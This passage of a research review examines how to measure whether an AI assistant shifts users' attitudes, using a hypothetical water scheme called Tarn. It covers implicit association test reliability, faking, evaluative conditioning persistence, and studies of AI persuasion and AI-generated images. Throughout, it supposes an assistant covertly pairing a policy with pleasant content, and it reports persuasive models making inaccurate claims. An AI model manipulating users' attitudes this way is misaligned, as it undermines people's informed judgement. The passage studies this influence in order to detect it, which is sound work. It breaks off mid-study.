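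Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and persistent critic of the test, lists several lower estimates in a blog post, Replication Index's *defund implicit bias research* (2020). One study found a correlation of 0.4 between tests a few hours apart, and a large study by Calvin Lai and colleagues found 0.22 to 0.30 over a few days. Greenwald and colleagues point out that Lai's team used fewer trials than they recommend, which would lower the figures. But researchers often shorten the test to save time, and anyone adding it to a study of chatbot conversations would be tempted to do the same.

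Stable scores might also partly reflect how people take tests. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, used statistical models to separate people's associations from their efforts to answer accurately. In six datasets covering 2,036 people, the processes behind accuracy were reasonably stable between sessions, but the associations were not.

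The standard error of measurement shows what these figures mean for one person. With a standard deviation of 0.4 and a test-retest reliability of 0.5, it is:

0.4 × √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.28

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.55, in each direction. The participant who scored 0.30 could therefore have a stable score anywhere from −0.25, a mild preference for Velm, to 0.85, a very strong preference for Tarn.

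Cummins and Hussey instead estimated the precision separately for each person, by drawing 2,000 random samples from that person's own trials and recalculating the score each time. On the race test, a score of 0 had an interval from −0.38 to 0.38, and a score of 0.35 had one from 0.02 to 0.68. Project Implicit, the website where millions of people have taken the test, used to call those scores "no bias" and "moderate" bias. These intervals are narrower than 0.55 either way, probably because resampling trials from one session doesn't measure how much the person's score would change by next week. Putting the internal consistency of 0.80 into the formula gives about 0.35 either way, close to what Cummins and Hussey found.

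The Implicit Association Test still did better than other implicit measures. Cummins and Hussey compared six such measures by counting how many people had scores detectably different from neutral. The share was 49 percentage points higher for the Implicit Association Test than for the Affect Misattribution Procedure, and 58 points higher than for evaluative priming. Repeating the test also improves reliability. Greenwald and colleagues cite data in which the average of eight tests, taken over two years, had a reliability of 0.89. However, few users of an assistant would take eight tests for a study of their attitude toward a single topic, such as a water scheme.

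Comparing groups is much easier because individual errors tend to cancel out. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the average D scores is 0.4 × √(2/200) = 0.04. A study of this size would very likely detect a true difference of 0.16, but it would detect a difference of 0.08, the d of 0.2 from the earlier example, only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference takes about 390 people per group. About 200 would be enough if the scores reflected only people's stable differences and no temporary variation. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that an assistant had no influence.

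### Whether the scores predict what people do

A precise score could still be unrelated to behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested this by correlating scores on race and ethnicity tests with measures of discrimination, such as how people treat or evaluate members of another group. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues combined 46 reports, with 5,433 participants, and found an average correlation of about 0.15, which accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in behaviour. Simple questions about prejudice predicted behaviour just as well.

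Benedek Kurdi and colleagues pooled 217 reports with 36,071 participants in 2019. When they analysed both kinds of measure together, each made a small separate contribution to predicting behaviour, 0.14 for the Implicit Association Test and 0.11 for explicit measures (both are standardised coefficients, on a scale similar to a correlation's). The results varied widely with the method. The average correlation was 0.37 in 13 studies that met all their criteria for a good design, such as a close match between the attitude and the behaviour, and 0.02 in six studies that did poorly on the same criteria. The higher figure suggests what careful measurement might achieve, but it is based on few studies.

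*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) is a joint study by researchers who had long disagreed about the test. They gave 2,114 White Americans several implicit, explicit and behavioural tasks, and used a statistical model that allowed for measurement error. Explicit measures explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, and implicit measures explained about 2.5% beyond that. The researchers accepted that both optimists and pessimists could find support in these results.

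Schimmack is among the pessimists, and he even objects to how the study established that its implicit tasks were valid. He argues in Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) that two of the tasks were versions of the Implicit Association Test and agreed partly because they share a procedure. Tasks that share a procedure can also share its errors, so they can agree and both be wrong. Other tasks agree with the test much less. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025) compared it with two tasks in which people must quickly tell weapons from harmless objects. The estimates of racial bias from those two tasks correlated moderately with each other and not at all with the estimates from the Implicit Association Test.

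The Affect Misattribution Procedure has a somewhat better record than the Implicit Association Test. *Development and initial validation of the implicit internalized sexual orientation stigma* cites meta-analyses that put the procedure's average correlation with behaviour at 0.35 and with explicit measures at 0.30. The figures for the two tests come from different studies, so they don't show that the procedure would do better on the same people.

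### When implicit scores change but behaviour does not

All of this concerns differences between people who already hold their attitudes, but someone studying an assistant's influence wants to know whether a change in the score goes with a change in anything else. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 experiments, with 87,418 participants in total, to test this. The experiments varied so much that the researchers used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures indirectly if other studies have compared each with a third.

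| Procedure, compared with a neutral one | Change in implicit score (Hedges' g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings that strengthen an existing association | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.28 |
| Pairings that weaken it | −0.23 | −0.30 to −0.16 |
| Giving people a goal to show less bias | −0.29 | −0.37 to −0.21 |
| Tiring people or dividing their attention | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.40 |
| Putting people in a positive mood | −0.06 | −0.24 to 0.11 |

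Pairings change implicit scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation, though the true effects may be smaller because the results showed signs of publication bias. Pairings that weakened an association changed explicit measures significantly less than implicit scores, and changed behaviour by only −0.10. By contrast, threatening people's sense of who they are barely changed implicit scores but changed behaviour by 0.39 in the six procedures that measured it.

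Forscher and colleagues then tested whether procedures changed behaviour by changing implicit scores (mediation). They found no evidence of this in 63 samples, and no evidence in 187 samples that changes in implicit scores led to changes in explicit ones.

This isn't conclusive, because noisy measures can hide a real causal chain. The average correlation between implicit scores and behaviour in their data was only 0.09. A pairing effect of 0.23 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.11, so we would expect the effect on behaviour through the implicit score to be at most about 0.11 × 0.09, or 0.01. Researchers could easily miss an effect that small, but it would also be too small to worry about unless better measures showed a closer connection between the scores and behaviour.

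Two features of the evidence limit what it implies about Tarn. Forscher and colleagues left out experiments that created new associations, for instance with fictitious people, so their results apply to things people already had feelings about. And in 93% of the samples, participants took the implicit test only during the session in which the researchers tried to change their scores, which leaves open whether any of the changes lasted.

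### The dispute over what the tests measure

Schimmack's main objection, in *The Implicit Association Test: A Method in Search of a Construct* (2021), is that there is little or no evidence that implicit tests have discriminant validity, meaning that they measure something other measures don't. They should have it if people hold implicit attitudes separate from the ones they report. Schimmack reanalysed studies that had used several implicit and several self-report measures, and the implicit scores looked like noisy measurements of the same attitudes that people describe when asked.

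Kurdi, Kate Ratliff and William Cunningham replied that the test can validly measure people's quick, unintended evaluations, even if the same underlying attitudes also shape what people say about themselves. Schimmack responded in Replication Index's *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2020), a draft that circulated before the exchange was printed. He argued that a second test of the same attitudes is worth having only if it improves predictions, and said he could find no improvement of practical importance.

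Researchers connected with Project Implicit have also objected that many people are surprised by their scores, which would be odd if the test measured only what people already knew about themselves. But Inzlicht, in *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, cites repeated findings that people can predict their implicit scores surprisingly well. These observations could both be true if people know roughly which group they favour but don't expect to see their preference labelled "strong".

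This dispute matters less for studying an assistant's influence than for studying prejudice. If Schimmack is right, the test is a second, noisier measure of the ordinary attitude to Tarn. It could still be useful if its errors have different causes from those of a rating scale, but it would no longer support the claim that an assistant had changed an attitude that residents couldn't report.

Researchers also dispute whether people taking the Affect Misattribution Procedure fail to notice that the first item they see, such as a name, is influencing them. Sean Hughes, Jamie Cummins and Ian Hussey asked people after each trial whether the first item had influenced their answer, and found a much larger effect when people said it had. *Measuring Implicit Attitudes Toward Digital Health Technologies in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in a small group of 27. When the first item appeared for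 75 milliseconds and people reported its influence, they called 92% of characters pleasant after a positive item and 4.5% after a negative one. When they reported no influence, the figures were 79% and 77%. The effect therefore seems to come more from people rating the first item on purpose than from their mistaking feelings about it for feelings about the character.

A team led by Kurdi responded with seven experiments involving 2,350 participants. They found the same link between the effect and reported influence when people judged someone else's answers, and even when the supposedly influential item appeared only after the answer. Awareness couldn't have caused the effect in those cases. People may see the answer "pleasant" after a puppy and infer that the puppy influenced it. The experiments show that reports of influence are poor evidence of awareness, but they don't rule out that some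 participants rate the first item deliberately.

### Why an IAT effect does not prove that an association was formed

Researchers have often taken a change in Implicit Association Test scores after pairings as a sign that an automatic link has formed in memory. The best evidence for this came from a 2013 experiment by Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan. Participants learned about families of alien creatures, some of which stopped a horrifying scream while others stopped a pleasant melody. When asked directly, participants sensibly preferred the creatures that stopped the scream. On the Implicit Association Test, they favoured the creatures that stopped the melody, as if only the sound mattered and not the fact that the creatures had stopped it.

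A dual-process account would predict this, since it attributes the ratings to reasoning and the test scores to automatic links. But Bading, Stahl and Rothermund (2020), in *Why a standard IAT effect cannot provide evidence for association formation*, proposed a different explanation, which they call similarity construction. When two categories share a key, a participant looks for something they have in common, because that makes the sorting easier. "Creatures that go with the melody" and "pleasant words" have pleasantness in common, so she can treat them as one group. She can work this out during the test from what she remembers, even if no link formed beforehand.

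The same could happen with Tarn. A resident who remembers that the assistant always mentioned the scheme beside sunshine and fresh bread could use that memory to group "Tarn" with "pleasant". She would sort faster and get a higher D score even if she had decided the scheme was bad.

### Faking and hints

Implicit measures make it harder to please the researcher, since a participant who wants to look enthusiastic about Tarn has to know which blocks matter. Once she knows, faking is fairly easy. Delaying every answer in blocks 6 and 7 by a tenth of a second raises her D score by about 0.4. Santos, Do Bú and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit association tests for all*, accept that people can fake the test when told to, but note that standard data cleaning often removes deliberately slow responses. It would not remove this delay, because the rule for slow responses excludes only trials longer than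 10 seconds.

Results collected by Forscher and colleagues suggest that milder hints matter too. Giving people a goal to show less bias changed scores by −0.38 on the Implicit Association Test and −0.14 on other implicit tasks. The effect was much larger (−1.07) in studies where people had also taken an implicit test beforehand, possibly because they had learned how it worked. So if a researcher tests residents both before and after they talk to the assistant, the first test may teach them how to change their scores.

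Santos and colleagues add that scores depend on whether people take the test in public or in private, and on how well they switch between tasks. Random assignment makes task-switching ability about equal across groups, but it does not correct for hints that only one group receives.

### Familiarity and recent exposure

D is a relative score, so it rises when people like Tarn more or like Velm less. An assistant that disparaged Velm and never mentioned Tarn could produce the same D score as one that praised Tarn. A version of the test with only one target category avoids this problem. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared this version with the standard test and two other tasks, using data from over 100,000 people, and found that it best predicted the outcomes studied. Researchers disagree about whether a D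 of zero means no preference, but this doesn't affect a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because any error in the zero point affects both groups equally.

Familiarity is a more serious problem for new products and policies. People are slow to sort things they don't know, and Greenwald and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar category can look disliked for that reason alone. If an assistant mentions Tarn 50 times in neutral sentences, residents will get quicker at recognising its logo and slogans, and their D scores may rise even though their opinion of the scheme hasn't changed. To rule this out, the control group has to see Tarn just as often, and everyone needs some practice with its logo and slogans before the test.

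Scores also depend on the immediate situation. Forscher and colleagues mention a study in which the presence of a Black experimenter changed implicit scores on race but not explicit ones, presumably without changing anyone's attitude toward Black people. A test taken just after a conversation may pick up what is still on the participant's mind, which is one reason Lai and colleagues tested people again after a delay. For the same reason, researchers who give the test right after showing people search results or AI-generated images should interpret the results cautiously.

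Taking the test twice also creates a false change, because people's first score tends to be further from zero than their later ones. If residents average −0.40 before talking to the assistant and −0.30 afterwards, the rise may come entirely from practice. A control group that takes the test twice without talking to the assistant would show how much of the rise comes from practice.

### Reading ratings and implicit scores together

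Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, reviewed the supposed advantages of implicit measures and concluded that it is usually better to ask people directly. They later clarified that they were referring to the measures and research questions they had reviewed. A self-report rating seems the better main measure for detecting an assistant's influence, since it is cheaper, more reliable and more closely related to behaviour. An implicit measure could still be worth adding to a large randomised study, because the two results together narrow down the possible explanations.

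| Rating of Tarn | Implicit score | Plausible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The attitude has changed, or participants took the hint on both measures |
| Rises | No clear change | A demand effect, or a real change that the noisier measure missed |
| No clear change | Rises | Familiarity, recent exposure, memory of the pairings, or a feeling that people don't act on or endorse |
| No clear change | No clear change | No influence, or too few participants |

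A rise in only the implicit score is the result most likely to attract attention, because it looks like influence that the residents haven't noticed, but it is also the hardest to interpret. *Pressured to be proud?* quotes a review by Gawronski and Corneille that found no evidence that implicit measures capture attitudes people are unaware of. If people press a key faster but don't change what they say or do, that is weak evidence that their attitude has changed.

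A rise in both measures also doesn't show that the assistant influenced people by association. In 2006 De Houwer told participants that certain invented words would appear with pleasant pictures and others with unpleasant ones, but didn't show them the pairs. Their scores on the Implicit Association Test still favoured the words they expected to see with pleasant pictures. If a plain statement can change the score, a good reason can too. A resident convinced by the argument about leaks might sort "Tarn" with "pleasant" as quickly as one who had only read about the lake.

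## How long the changes last

Most of the experiments described so far measured attitudes within minutes of exposure. But the consultation on Tarn may open weeks after a resident last read about the lake, when an effect that fades overnight would hardly matter. Her liking for Tarn could fade with time. It could also weaken as she keeps seeing the name with nothing pleasant next to it, which psychologists call extinction. Or it could stay tied to the setting where she acquired it, so that she likes Tarn in the chat window but not on the council's questionnaire. An attitude may survive one of time, extinction and a change of setting but not the others, so each needs its own experiment.

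### Faces rated again after two months

Baeyens and colleagues retested 31 of their 32 students two months after pairing neutral faces with liked and disliked ones. On the first day, the students rated the neutral faces paired with liked faces 30.5 points higher than those paired with disliked faces. Two months later, the gap was 28.9 points.

Part of that gap existed before any pairing. When a student had rated too few faces at exactly zero, the researchers used slightly liked faces for the pleasant pairs and slightly disliked ones for the unpleasant pairs, which put the two sets about 8 points apart. Subtracting this leaves a change of about 22 points at first and between 20 and 21 two months later, so more than 90% of the change remained. The students had already rated the faces twice after the pairings and might have been repeating those ratings, though few people could remember a mark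 on a 200-point line for two months.

The researchers also asked the students whether their opinion of each face had changed since the first rating. For about three-quarters of the targets with liked partners, the students said their opinion had not changed, although their ratings of those faces had risen by 13 points on average. None of the students who reported a change attributed it to the pairings. This is rare evidence on whether people know that a pairing influenced them, but it isn't strong, since a student may have forgotten what she thought two months earlier.

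Other studies of new attitudes have found similar results. *On the Stability of Evaluative Conditioning Effects* reports that conditioned liking held steady for a week on both direct and indirect measures, whether or not participants had rated the targets straight after the pairings. The effect depended on remembering whether a target had been paired with something pleasant or unpleasant, yet it stayed the same size while memory got worse. This is hard to explain if people judge a target by recalling what it was paired with, because the effect should then shrink as memory fades. Perhaps people form an opinion while the pairing is fresh and later remember only the opinion.

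*Evaluating an internet-delivered fear conditioning and extinction protocol using response times* followed people for longer, an average of 52 days. Participants still gave more negative ratings to the stimulus that had signalled something unpleasant than to the one that hadn't (d = 0.46). However, only 33 of the 70 people with complete data came back, and they may have differed from the rest.

### Nine interventions on racial preferences

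Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, got a very different result with about 6,300 non-Black students. They tested whether the effects would last for nine interventions that had lowered scores on the race Implicit Association Test in an earlier study. Each student went through one intervention or none, took the test immediately, and took it again online later. The delay averaged about three days in the first experiment and two in the second, which had five times as many students.

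In one intervention, students read a vivid story in which a White man attacks them and a Black man rescues them. Two others paired Black faces with pleasant words. Another was a sham that taught students how to fake the test. The table gives the pooled results for five of the nine interventions, as the reduction in preference for White people compared with the control group.

| Intervention | d at once | d days later (95% interval) |
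|---|---|---|
| Instructions for faking the test (sham) | 1.03 | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Vivid story of attack and rescue | 0.52 | 0.07 (−0.05 to 0.18) |
| A plan to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.24) |
| Pairing, while counting Black faces shown with good words | 0.26 | 0.09 (−0.03 to 0.21) |
| Pairing, while memorising the words | 0.15 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.13) |

All nine interventions worked immediately, but none had a significant effect at the second test by the strict threshold the researchers had set (p < 0.01). The plan to think "good" came closest, but the researchers judged it a likely false positive because they had run so many tests. The average effect of the eight genuine interventions fell from 0.35 to 0.06, about a sixth of its original size. Students who came back sooner kept no more of the change than those who came back later, which suggests that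 most of the fading happened within a day or so. Explicit preferences didn't change at either test.

The sham intervention makes the immediate effects look less impressive. Students who had learned to fake the test did so when told to and then stopped, though their attitudes had presumably never changed. Several of the genuine interventions also ended by telling students to keep the story in mind, or to think "Black = Good", during the test. Some of the effect that later disappeared may therefore have come from following instructions rather than from a change in attitude.

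The two pairing procedures included no such instruction, but their initial effects were small and therefore hard to track over time. For the counting version, the interval at the second test extends up to 0.21, so most of the original 0.26 effect could have lasted undetected. The result for the memorising version is less uncertain, because its interval extends only to 0.13.

Lai and colleagues count 22 earlier studies on changing implicit associations that tested people beyond a single session. Nine found lasting change, seven found none and six had mixed results. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues have since found a shift in implicit scores three days after people searched for images online.

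Liking for strangers' faces lasted two months, while changes in racial preferences disappeared within days. The different measures may partly explain this, since the Implicit Association Test is much noisier. But a more likely reason is that the students had no earlier opinion of the faces to return to and probably never saw them again outside the laboratory. They had years of associations about race before the study and went back to the same surroundings afterwards. A newly invented water scheme is more like the faces, at least until people in the town start debating it.

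### Pairing as an intervention

*Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) is a meta-analysis of attempts to use pairing to change existing attitudes and behaviour, such as unhealthy habits. Across 505 effect sizes from 23,845 participants, the average effect was 0.21 (Hedges' g). That is less than half the 0.52 that Hofmann and colleagues found for evaluative conditioning in general, which would fit with existing attitudes being harder to change than new ones. There were some signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be even smaller.

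Effects were larger immediately than after a delay. They were also larger on attitudes and behaviour than on what people said they intended to do, which is a little surprising, because it is easier to say one will drink less than to do it. The effect on behaviour also seems to conflict with Forscher and colleagues' finding that pairings barely changed behaviour, though they studied a different set of experiments, all of which included an implicit measure. The reviewers conclude that pairing is "minimally efficient" for changing attitudes and behaviour.

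The way stimuli are paired may affect how much of the change lasts. In *Effect of evaluative conditioning on implicit and explicit attitudes toward alcohol* (2017), a study of 114 people, showing the two stimuli one after the other influenced purchase intentions more than showing them together, both immediately and a week later.

### Seeing the target on its own

Suppose the resident stops using the assistant but keeps seeing "Tarn" on plain council notices. If she likes Tarn because she expects something pleasant to follow the name, each notice should weaken her liking, just as dogs stop salivating at a bell once food no longer follows it.

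Conditioned liking seems to persist even when the targets are later shown alone. After the pairings, Baeyens and colleagues showed each target alone five or ten times, and the gap between the two kinds of target narrowed only from 30.5 points to 29.1. *Resistance to extinction of human evaluative conditioning using a between-subjects design* describes two more experiments in which showing the targets alone made no difference. In *Resistance to extinction in evaluative conditioning*, the unpleasant stimulus was an electric shock. Once the shocks stopped, participants' skin soon stopped reacting as if one were coming, but the targets still acted as unpleasant primes. People can evidently still dislike a thing after learning that it no longer predicts anything bad.

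Hofmann and colleagues nevertheless found smaller effects, on average, in studies that had shown the target alone. In *Is evaluative conditioning really resistant to extinction?*, Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer (2015) offer a way to reconcile these results. In three experiments with 784 people, seeing the targets alone weakened the effect on ratings only among participants who had already rated the targets once after the pairings. It never weakened the effect on an evaluative priming task. They concluded that participants had changed how they expressed a judgement rather than the underlying attitude. Whether or not they are right, the result suggests that asking people for an opinion once in a follow-up study may alter the answers they give later.

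Whether the changes last also depends on what people attend to. In *Extinction of likes and dislikes*, Vanaelst, Spruyt and colleagues showed students striped patches paired with pleasant or unpleasant photographs. Either the number of stripes or their angle predicted which kind of photograph would appear. The students then saw each patch five times without a photograph while sorting the patches. Some sorted by whether a patch was positive or negative, some by the feature that had predicted the photographs, and some by the feature that hadn't. Only the last group showed a clear loss of conditioned liking (d = 0.43). On this evidence, a resident who studies a notice to work out her bill might lose some of her conditioned liking for Tarn, whereas one who only notices that she likes the scheme would keep it.

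### Carrying the attitude to another setting

After two months, Baeyens and colleagues retested half of the students in the original room and the other half in a laboratory full of measuring equipment. The changes in how much students liked the faces lasted equally well in both groups. But with only about 15 students in each room, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

Settings seem to matter more when people have learned conflicting things. In *Generalization Versus Contextualization in Automatic Evaluation Revisited*, Gawronski, Hu and colleagues pooled 30 experiments from their own laboratories, with 3,142 participants. They included every relevant study regardless of its result, and 20 of the 30 were unpublished, so publication bias is much less of a concern than usual.

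In a typical experiment, a participant reads good things about a stranger against, say, a yellow background, then bad things about him against a blue one. She then sees his picture on yellow, on blue and on a new colour, and an implicit measure (usually the Affect Misattribution Procedure) records her reaction to each. The researchers expected her to pay little attention to the background while forming a first impression, but to notice it when something surprising contradicted that impression. She would then associate the bad information with the blue background, and her first impression would return on any other background.

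The first impression returned weakly. Compared with reactions on the blue background, reactions shifted back towards the first impression by d = 0.25 on the original colour (95% interval 0.18 to 0.32) and by d = 0.17 on the new one (0.11 to 0.24). The theory behind the prediction had less support, because making people attend to the first background didn't reduce the effect on a new colour, as the theory said it should.

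Suppose a resident first hears of Tarn from a cheerful assistant, then learns at a public meeting that her own bill would rise. If these results extend to her case, some of her original warmth toward Tarn may return when she next opens the assistant or fills in the questionnaire at home. Her situation is very different from an experiment with coloured screens, and the participants had learned from statements about a person, not from pairings. Still, the results suggest that correcting an impression in one place may not fully correct it in another.

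A change in liking can also spread from the target to other things. *Guilty by Mere Association* (Walther, 2002) reports five experiments in which pairing a target person with someone disliked also lowered opinions of other people whom participants already connected with the target. The effect persisted after participants saw the target alone. An assistant that made residents dislike Tarn might therefore also lower their opinion of the councillor who proposed it, and a researcher who asked only about Tarn would miss this.

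### Framing and AI arguments at follow-up

Studies disagree about how long framing effects last, and much seems to depend on what people hear between the first message and the follow-up. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) found that a framed newspaper article on campaign finance no longer had an effect after ten days. Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese (2011) found that news frames still had effects after two weeks, mainly among people with moderate political knowledge. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010) showed people opposing messages at different times. Many participants gave most weight to the message they read last because the earlier one had faded. People who formed a firm opinion as they read held on to it better.

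Evidence from television advertising is less artificial. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when a Texas governor's campaign ads aired in different parts of the state. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect was gone a week or two later. Campaign ads mix claims with music and flags, so we can't tell how much of the faded effect came from each.

The best-known early result on arguments made by AI comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). About 2,200 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people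 in Britain. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, some of them inaccurate. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the change in political attitudes remained.

| Study | What changed | Delay | Share of the change left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baeyens and colleagues, pairing | Liking for unfamiliar faces | Two months | About 93% |
| Lai and colleagues, the two pairing procedures | Implicit racial preference | Two to three days | About 25%, not distinguishable from zero |
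| Costello and colleagues, AI arguments | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI arguments | Political attitudes | One month | 36% to 42% |

How long a change in attitude lasts is a poor clue to whether argument or association caused it. The table doesn't support the natural expectation that reasons last and associations fade. Each kind of influence lasted in one study and shrank in another. These differences could easily come from the subject matter, since people hear competing views on politics every day but few about a face they saw in a psychology laboratory.

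### What one session can miss

All of these studies delivered the influence in one sitting or over a short campaign, whereas someone may use an assistant every day for years. An effect too small to detect after one conversation could still build up. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each session moves a user's attitude by d = 0.05 and that 90% of the accumulated shift survives until the next session. After *n* sessions the total is:

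0.05 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.9² + … = 0.05 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

As *n* grows, this approaches 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, ten times the effect of one session. The total depends heavily on the share that survives.

| Share surviving to the next session | After 1 session | After 5 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

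A researcher needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations after one session. If each session adds that much and 90% of the accumulated effect survives to the next session, about 80 people per group would be enough after 20 sessions. A one-session study with a few hundred participants would almost certainly detect no effect, so it could not distinguish an assistant whose influence levels off at 0.07 from one whose influence reaches 0.5.

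The experiments above don't settle which row is realistic. The results for faces suggest a high survival rate, and those for racial preferences suggest a low one. If a change decays at a constant rate and 40% of it is left after a month, about 97% survives each day. Daily sessions that each added 0.05 would then push the total towards 1.7, putting the average user above about 95% of people who had never used the assistant. That is hard to believe, and the least reliable assumption is probably that every session adds the same amount. Walther and colleagues cite a limit of about 20 pairings. If that limit also applies across sessions, an assistant that praised Tarn five times a day would reach it by the fourth day.

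None of these experiments measured the same people after each of many sessions, so they offer no direct evidence of a steady build-up. The closest to a long-term test is a set of three trials that Joseph Franklin and colleagues published in 2016. People with a history of self-injury had a month's access to a phone game that repeatedly paired images related to self-injury with unpleasant ones. They reported fewer episodes of self-injury during that month than people with a control version of the game, but the benefit had gone a month after access ended. If 90% of an effect remained from one day to the next, only about 4% would be left after 30 days, which is consistent with this result, but any lower daily rate would be too.

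## Controlled experiments with AI-generated words and images

Fractals, strangers' faces and invented words let psychologists control exactly which things appear together, but few people encounter them outside a laboratory. Researchers have recently run similar experiments with AI output such as pictures, suggested phrases and shopping advice. These experiments are closer to the case of the resident and her assistant, but they are harder to interpret, because an AI system that changes the tone of its output usually changes the content too, and the new content may give people reasons to change their minds.

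### Searching for pictures of occupations

The forerunner of the image experiments used a search engine instead of generative AI. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 Americans each looked up 22 occupations, drawn at random from a list of 54 in science, technology and the arts. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture for each occupation. Another searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

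The pictures were far more gendered than the texts, because a news story can mention a doctor without using "he" or "she", but a photograph of one usually shows a man or a woman. The image group's ratings were also more gendered. Ignoring direction, their average was 0.06 further from zero than the averages of the other two groups, which hardly differed from each other. For "model", the average rating was −0.32 after reading texts and −0.62 after seeing pictures.

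Participants then took an Implicit Association Test that paired men with science and women with liberal arts. The image group's D score was 0.11 higher than that of the control group, which had looked up apples. The text group scored about halfway between the two and did not differ reliably from either. Three days later, the image group was still the only one that scored significantly above the control group, so the effect lasted longer than most of those that Lai and colleagues tracked. However, Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results suggestive, because these scores were less stable than the ratings across their two preregistered studies.

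A page of search results is also evidence about who does which job. Someone who sees only male carpenters may conclude that most carpenters are men, which is roughly the kind of belief the rating scale measured. Participants' ratings could therefore change without any change in how much they liked carpenters.

### AI images with a controlled gender ratio

In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) had more control over what people saw. Across three studies, 1,881 Americans believed they were evaluating a prototype image generator. They picked prompts from a list, saw four pictures for each, and judged how many looked like real photographs. Twelve of the prompts were occupations, half stereotypically male (such as physicist) and half stereotypically female (such as nurse).

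All the pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, a publicly available image generator, but the researchers decided how many in each set of four showed a woman. They selected the pictures at random from a larger set for each participant, so one striking picture couldn't explain a difference between groups. When the researchers didn't control the gender mix, at least three-quarters of the generator's pictures for every occupation matched the stereotype. Women appeared in 2% of its pictures of software developers, although they hold about 20% of those jobs in the United States.

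Participants then took an Implicit Association Test. A positive D score meant they sorted faster when one key was for men and brilliance and the other was for women and friendliness.

| Pictures for each occupation | Mean D, Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image task at all | | 0.18 | |
| None, only objects such as a DVD | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All four match the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
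| At least three match it | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| All four contradict it | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not raise the scores. In Study 1, pictures that contradicted the stereotype lowered them by d = 0.29 compared with pictures of objects (95% interval 0.07 to 0.50). In Study 2, the same comparison was not significant (d = 0.13), but the difference from people who had done no image task was barely significant (d = 0.21, p = 0.049). In Study 3, the effect disappeared, and scores were slightly higher after the contradicting pictures (d = −0.08). The average d for the three comparisons with pictures of objects is about 0.11 (interval roughly −0.01 to 0.24).

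Sim and colleagues point out that they ran Study 3 in February 2025, just after a presidential inauguration, when people may have been tired of news about diversity policies and AI. That may explain the result, but a true effect of about 0.1 would also fairly often produce one clear success, one borderline result and one failure. Studies 1 and 2 also differed in who responded most. Frequent users of image generators stood out only in the first, and older people only in the second.

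The researchers suggest that stereotypical pictures had no effect because the bias was already strong, so a few more pictures of male physicists could add little. The test still had room to register a stronger bias, since the mean score was 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.34, and more than a quarter of the participants scored below zero if the scores follow a bell curve. Any ceiling would therefore have to be in what people learn from the pictures. Somebody who has seen thousands of male physicists in films and textbooks learns almost nothing from seeing four more, but is surprised to see four women.

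That account predicts the contrast in Study 1 but doesn't easily explain the result for the mixed pictures. Showing two women among four physicists also departs from the stereotype, but it didn't lower scores. The account also doesn't fit well with the search experiment, where stereotypical pictures raised scores. A D difference of 0.11 would be a d of about 0.3 if scores in that experiment varied as much as they did here, and the interval for the fully stereotypical pictures allows an increase of at most 0.16. However, the two experiments used different tests, and people who searched Google may have paid closer attention because they had more occupations to look up and had to choose a picture for each.

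The groups who saw occupations differed only in the gender ratio they were shown, which makes this one of the cleaner designs. But people may treat the ratio as information about the world, or a fresh memory of it may help them sort during the test. Explicit endorsement of the stereotype did not change in Study 1, so there is no sign that people drew a conclusion they were willing to state.

### Trait words in a job evaluation

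A writing assistant can put associations into a person's own sentences. For *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) recruited 672 people to compare Jennifer and John, two equally qualified candidates for a financial analyst job. Participants read both résumés and then wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory, while an assistant suggested completions for their phrases. They had to look at suggestions at least eight times but did not have to accept any.

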